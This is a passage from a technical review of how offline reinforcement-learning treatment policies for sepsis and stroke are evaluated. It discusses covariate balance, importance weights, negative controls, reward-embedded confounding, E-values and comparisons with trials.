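If the action probabilities are right, weighting should make patients who received different treatments alike in their recorded characteristics. This is easy to check for one decision. For later decisions, the comparison has to be among patients who had the same earlier treatments, because those treatments change the characteristics being compared.

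The HIV trial from the first section shows why. With the correct weights, 50% of the "always treat" group have a low CD4 count before the second decision, compared with 75% of the "never treat" group. The first treatment causes this gap, so the gap doesn't mean the weights are wrong. Among people who got the first treatment, weighting by the second decision alone gives 50% low counts both in those treated again and in those not, as correct weights should.

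Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied a balance check to the usual sepsis set-up, with the same data source, four-hour steps and 25 actions. They fitted models of the clinicians' choices, weighted the patients, and compared recorded variables between pairs of treatment sequences. They repeated this with fluid doses as the only action, and with episodes cut short. The table gives the number of decisions over which weighting improved the typical variable's balance in held-out data.

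| Longest episode allowed | Fluids and vasopressors (25 actions) | Fluids only (5 actions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 decisions | 2 | 2 |
| 5 decisions | 2 | 5 |
| 8 decisions | 3 | 4 |
| 13 decisions | 2 | 4 |
| 18 decisions | 2 | 4 |

Spear and colleagues offer two explanations. Hidden confounding or a wrong model of the clinicians' choices may be biasing studies of this kind, or the diagnostic may be too noisy over long horizons to assess them. They conclude that in either case nobody can call the existing studies statistically robust.

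Noise could explain most of the result. With 25 actions, three decisions allow 15,625 possible sequences, nearly as many as the number of stays in the AI Clinician's data. With five actions, reaching that number takes six decisions, and balance lasted longer. When Spear and colleagues cut their training data to the size of the test data, balance failed as early as it had in the test data.

Spear and colleagues measure imbalance by dividing the difference between two groups by its standard error. Groups that differ only by chance would average about 0.8, and a comparison in which one patient dominates the weighting gives about 1. The customary limit of 0.25 was designed for differences measured in standard deviations, and they concede that it may not apply to their measure. Their finding that the studies exceed it therefore means little. Their comparison also doesn't hold earlier treatments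 fixed, so some of the later imbalance could be an effect of those treatments.

Hidden confounding is harder to show from these data. An auditor can check balance only on recorded variables, although Spear and colleagues describe it as a test for hidden confounding. If the model of the clinicians' choices fits the records, the recorded variables will balance however strongly an unrecorded one influenced treatment. If the model uses only the current state, a persistent confounder may show up indirectly, because earlier treatments would still help to predict the next one.

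An auditor could test whether noise explains the imbalance by simulating records of the same size in which the action probabilities are known exactly. If balance also fails after two decisions in the simulated records, its failure in the real records is not evidence of bias. The value estimate would still be unreliable, though, because importance sampling uses the same weights, and weights too noisy to compare average blood pressure between groups are also too noisy to compare survival.

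Two common remedies for noisy weights make the balance check useless. Clipping caps the largest weights, but after enough decisions every weight reaches the cap, and the weighted comparison becomes the same as the unweighted one. Normalizing divides the weights by their total, so the last patient left with a given sequence gets a weight of 1 whatever the action probabilities were. Spear and colleagues found that both remedies made balance look good at late steps, so a report of balance at step 15 with clipped weights is only weak evidence of balance.

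### The remaining checks on the sepsis claim

Komorowski and colleagues varied part of their analysis by estimating the clinicians' behaviour from 500 different clusterings of the data while keeping the AI policy fixed. The policy's 95% lower bound was above the clinicians' upper bound in 66.4% of them. In about a third of cases, then, changing how patients were grouped was enough to remove the clear advantage. All 500 estimates used the same method on the same variables, so they don't test whether another estimator would give a similar result or how much hidden confounding it would take to overturn the claim. The study would need to use FQE to test the first and report $\Gamma$ to address the second.

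To test shorter horizons, an analyst can evaluate a policy that follows the new policy for the first $k$ decisions and the clinicians after that, using the same final outcome. This requires only the first $k$ probability ratios. If the gain appears only at values of $k$ where the effective sample size is very small, it is probably noise. A gain that grows steadily from the start could be real or could come from confounding, which alone produced this pattern for a useless treatment in the example with no states.

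A negative control is a comparison whose answer is known in advance, usually that there is no effect. For instance, analysts might check whether a treatment "changes" a test result from the day before it was given. The AI Clinician paper contains something close to a negative control, because it also estimated the value of never giving fluids or vasopressors. Jeter and colleagues noticed that this policy scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models. Giving too much fluid may harm some patients, but withholding vasopressors from everyone in shock is very unlikely to save lives.

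Jeter and colleagues blame importance sampling. They argue that patients who die despite good care lower the clinicians' score but drop out of the evaluation of any policy that would have treated them differently. This would not distort the evaluation if the probabilities were correct and overlap were good, because similar patients who went untreated would represent them. But hardly any very sick patients in an intensive care unit go untreated, so overlap is poor. The few who do are probably less ill than their recorded state suggests, which would confound the comparison. The control shows that something is wrong with the evaluation, but not whether poor overlap or confounding matters more.

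They also rebuilt the system and found a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended level for hours while the rebuilt policy advised no treatment. This is suggestive, but their policy is not the published one. They did not have the original code, used one-hour steps, and selected 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that their system had demonstrated how reinforcement learning could be used to make useful recommendations. That is a weaker claim than one about lives saved, and the original paper had called for prospective trials.

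### A gain that depended on the reward

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) audited his own result. He had used data from 44,894 stroke patients in a Korean registry to learn a policy for drugs that prevent clots, with one decision in the acute phase and one at discharge. The main outcome was disability after three months on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). One point on the scale corresponds to 0.167 in the reward.

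FQE estimated the policy's value to be 0.0069 higher than the physicians' (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early deterioration in hospital raised the estimated gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). That is 0.06 of a point of disability, which would be clinically trivial even if the gain were real. The p-values also come from 15 cross-validation runs on overlapping data, which makes the gains look more certain than they are.

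Rhee suspected that the reward mostly measured how ill patients had been on arrival. He trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from baseline information, subtracted the prediction from the final reward, and learned and evaluated a policy again. He did the same with the deterioration penalty. Crossing the two changes gives a factorial design, with four versions of the reward:

| Estimated gain | Penalty as recorded | Penalty minus prediction |
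|---|---|---|
| Final reward as recorded | +0.0101 | about +0.006 |
| Final reward minus prediction | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

(The figure of 0.006 follows from the average effects that Rhee reports.) Adjusting only the final reward lowers the gain by 0.0167, which is more than the whole original gain. Adjusting the penalty as well raises it again, though only to +0.0025 (p = 0.291, 95% interval −0.002 to +0.007). Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding". With disability after one year as the outcome, the gain fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004.

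### Why the E-value missed it

Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the E-value in 2017. It is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded variable would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an observed risk ratio $RR$:

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, compared with 3.4 for a risk ratio of 2. An E-value that high would normally mean that only an extremely strong hidden confounder could explain the gain.

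Rhee correctly explains that the E-value concerns unrecorded variables, whereas the trouble here came from recorded severity that entered through the reward. The calculation also has a simpler fault, which is that it depends on the standard error. A policy's gain is not a risk ratio, so Rhee converted it with $RR=\exp(\text{gain}/\text{standard error})$, and a gain of 0.0101 became a risk ratio of 9.4. With this formula, even a tiny real gain would get an enormous E-value if the sample were large enough. Treating the 15 cross-validation runs as independent, instead of counting only three as the default does, raises the E-value from 18 to 302 without changing the gain. More data do not reduce confounding, so a measure of robustness to confounding should not grow with precision.

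Rhee calls the conversion non-standard and says it probably overstates the risk ratio. The usual conversion for continuous outcomes is $RR\approx\exp(0.91\,d)$, where $d$ is the gain divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. Disability scores in the registry have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so $d$ is about 0.036, the risk ratio is 1.03 and the E-value is about 1.2. A very weak hidden confounder could then explain the gain, and the check would have flagged the problem.

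### What the adjusted reward can and cannot show

Subtracting baseline prognosis should not change the comparison between two fixed policies. Both policies start with the same patients, so a prediction $f(X_0)$ that depends only on the starting state lowers both values equally:

$$\big(V(\pi_e)-\mathbb{E}[f(X_0)]\big)-\big(V(\pi_b)-\mathbb{E}[f(X_0)]\big)=V(\pi_e)-V(\pi_b)$$

Prognosis in the reward is therefore not a bias in itself, and the fall from 0.0101 to 0.0025 must have come from something else. There are several possible causes. Rhee learned a new policy under each reward, so each of the table's four cells compares a different policy with the physicians. The adjusted reward also dropped an extra penalty for death and a bonus for a very good outcome. The FQE regressions may have fitted the raw outcome poorly and attributed some of the effect of prognosis to treatment. And the prediction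 model used 743 variables while the policy's state had 421, so it may have corrected for recorded confounders that the state left out.

Keeping both policies fixed and subtracting only the prediction would rule out the first two explanations. If the gain still disappeared, adding the missing variables to the FQE regressions would show whether omitting them was the cause.

The adjustment may also remove real benefit. Treatment depends on baseline characteristics, so a model that predicts outcomes from those characteristics absorbs some of the treatment's effect. Rhee estimates, based on statins, that it absorbs at most 27%, and that correcting for this would raise an intermediate estimate from +0.0033 to only +0.0045. The loss may be larger if the predictors include variables recorded after treatment. Rhee describes them as available at admission, but says he built the policy's state by removing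 discharge disability, length of stay and other variables from the same list. If the prediction model kept those variables, the adjustment subtracted outcomes that the acute treatment could already have influenced, and the 27% limit would not cover that.

The estimated gain was too fragile to act on. But the study does not show that the policy had no benefit, or that hidden confounding caused the original estimate.

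The claim would already have failed earlier checks on the list. The effective sample size was 93.6 patients out of 44,894, or 0.21%, after only two decisions. The largest weight was $9.8\times10^{14}$. To produce it, the fitted model must have given at least one of the patient's two actual treatments a probability below one in 30 million, which suggests that it modeled the physicians' choices badly. A clipped doubly robust estimate differed from the FQE estimate by 0.055, eight times the gain of 0.0069. With the adjusted final reward, the difference fell to 0.007 and met Rhee's limit of 0.02, but that limit is larger than any gain FQE estimated in the study.

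None of this is evidence about how confounding grows with the number of decisions. The study has only two decisions, and 98.3% of the state variables hardly change between them, so it is close to a one-decision problem.

### Estimates set beside trials and deployment

An observational estimate put heart disease 40–50% lower with the treatment tested in the Women's Health Initiative, but the trial showed harm. This remains the starkest gap between observational and trial results in this literature, though it concerned one continuing treatment and not a policy that responds to the patient. The stroke registry allows some smaller comparisons because Rhee also estimated the effects of individual treatments with a doubly robust method.

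Trials have shown that anticoagulants prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In the registry, however, the rate of recurrences of any kind within three months was one percentage point higher among such patients who received anticoagulants than among those who did not (p = 0.019). Rhee warns against trusting this result, since the treated patients had had more severe strokes and only 527 patients were untreated. The method failed this check because adjusting for hundreds of recorded variables still left enough error to make a treatment known to help look harmful, at least over this short period.

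The registry shows mortality 0.5 points lower with two antiplatelet drugs together (p = 0.019), but no reduction in recurrent ischaemic stroke. Two trials, CHANCE and POINT, found the opposite pattern, with fewer strokes but no fewer deaths, yet Rhee calls the lower mortality consistent with them. The trials enrolled people soon after minor strokes or warning attacks, so differences between the patients may explain some of the discrepancy.

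Simulated deployment can isolate a single cause. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) trained policies on records resampled into regular time steps, then ran them in a simulated trial where decisions came at irregular intervals. The policies adapted poorly. Standard retrospective evaluation did not detect the problem when its records had the same artificial schedule as the training data. An auditor should therefore ask for an evaluation on records with their original timing.

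*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) used the AI Clinician's dose suggestions in 24 patient scenarios to see how advice changed what doctors prescribed. This does not test the claim about survival, because doctors can be persuaded by wrong advice.

For a fair comparison with a trial, the offline study has to use the trial's entry criteria, starting point, treatments, outcome and follow-up. Epidemiologists call this target trial emulation, and Spear and colleagues found no reinforcement learning study of sepsis dosing or ventilator weaning that had done it. Agreement with the trial is good evidence for the offline estimate only if the trial is large enough to detect an error in it. In the hospital where failure is permanent, a 60-patient trial would miss the error in the 100-hour estimate almost half the time, at the usual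 5% significance level.
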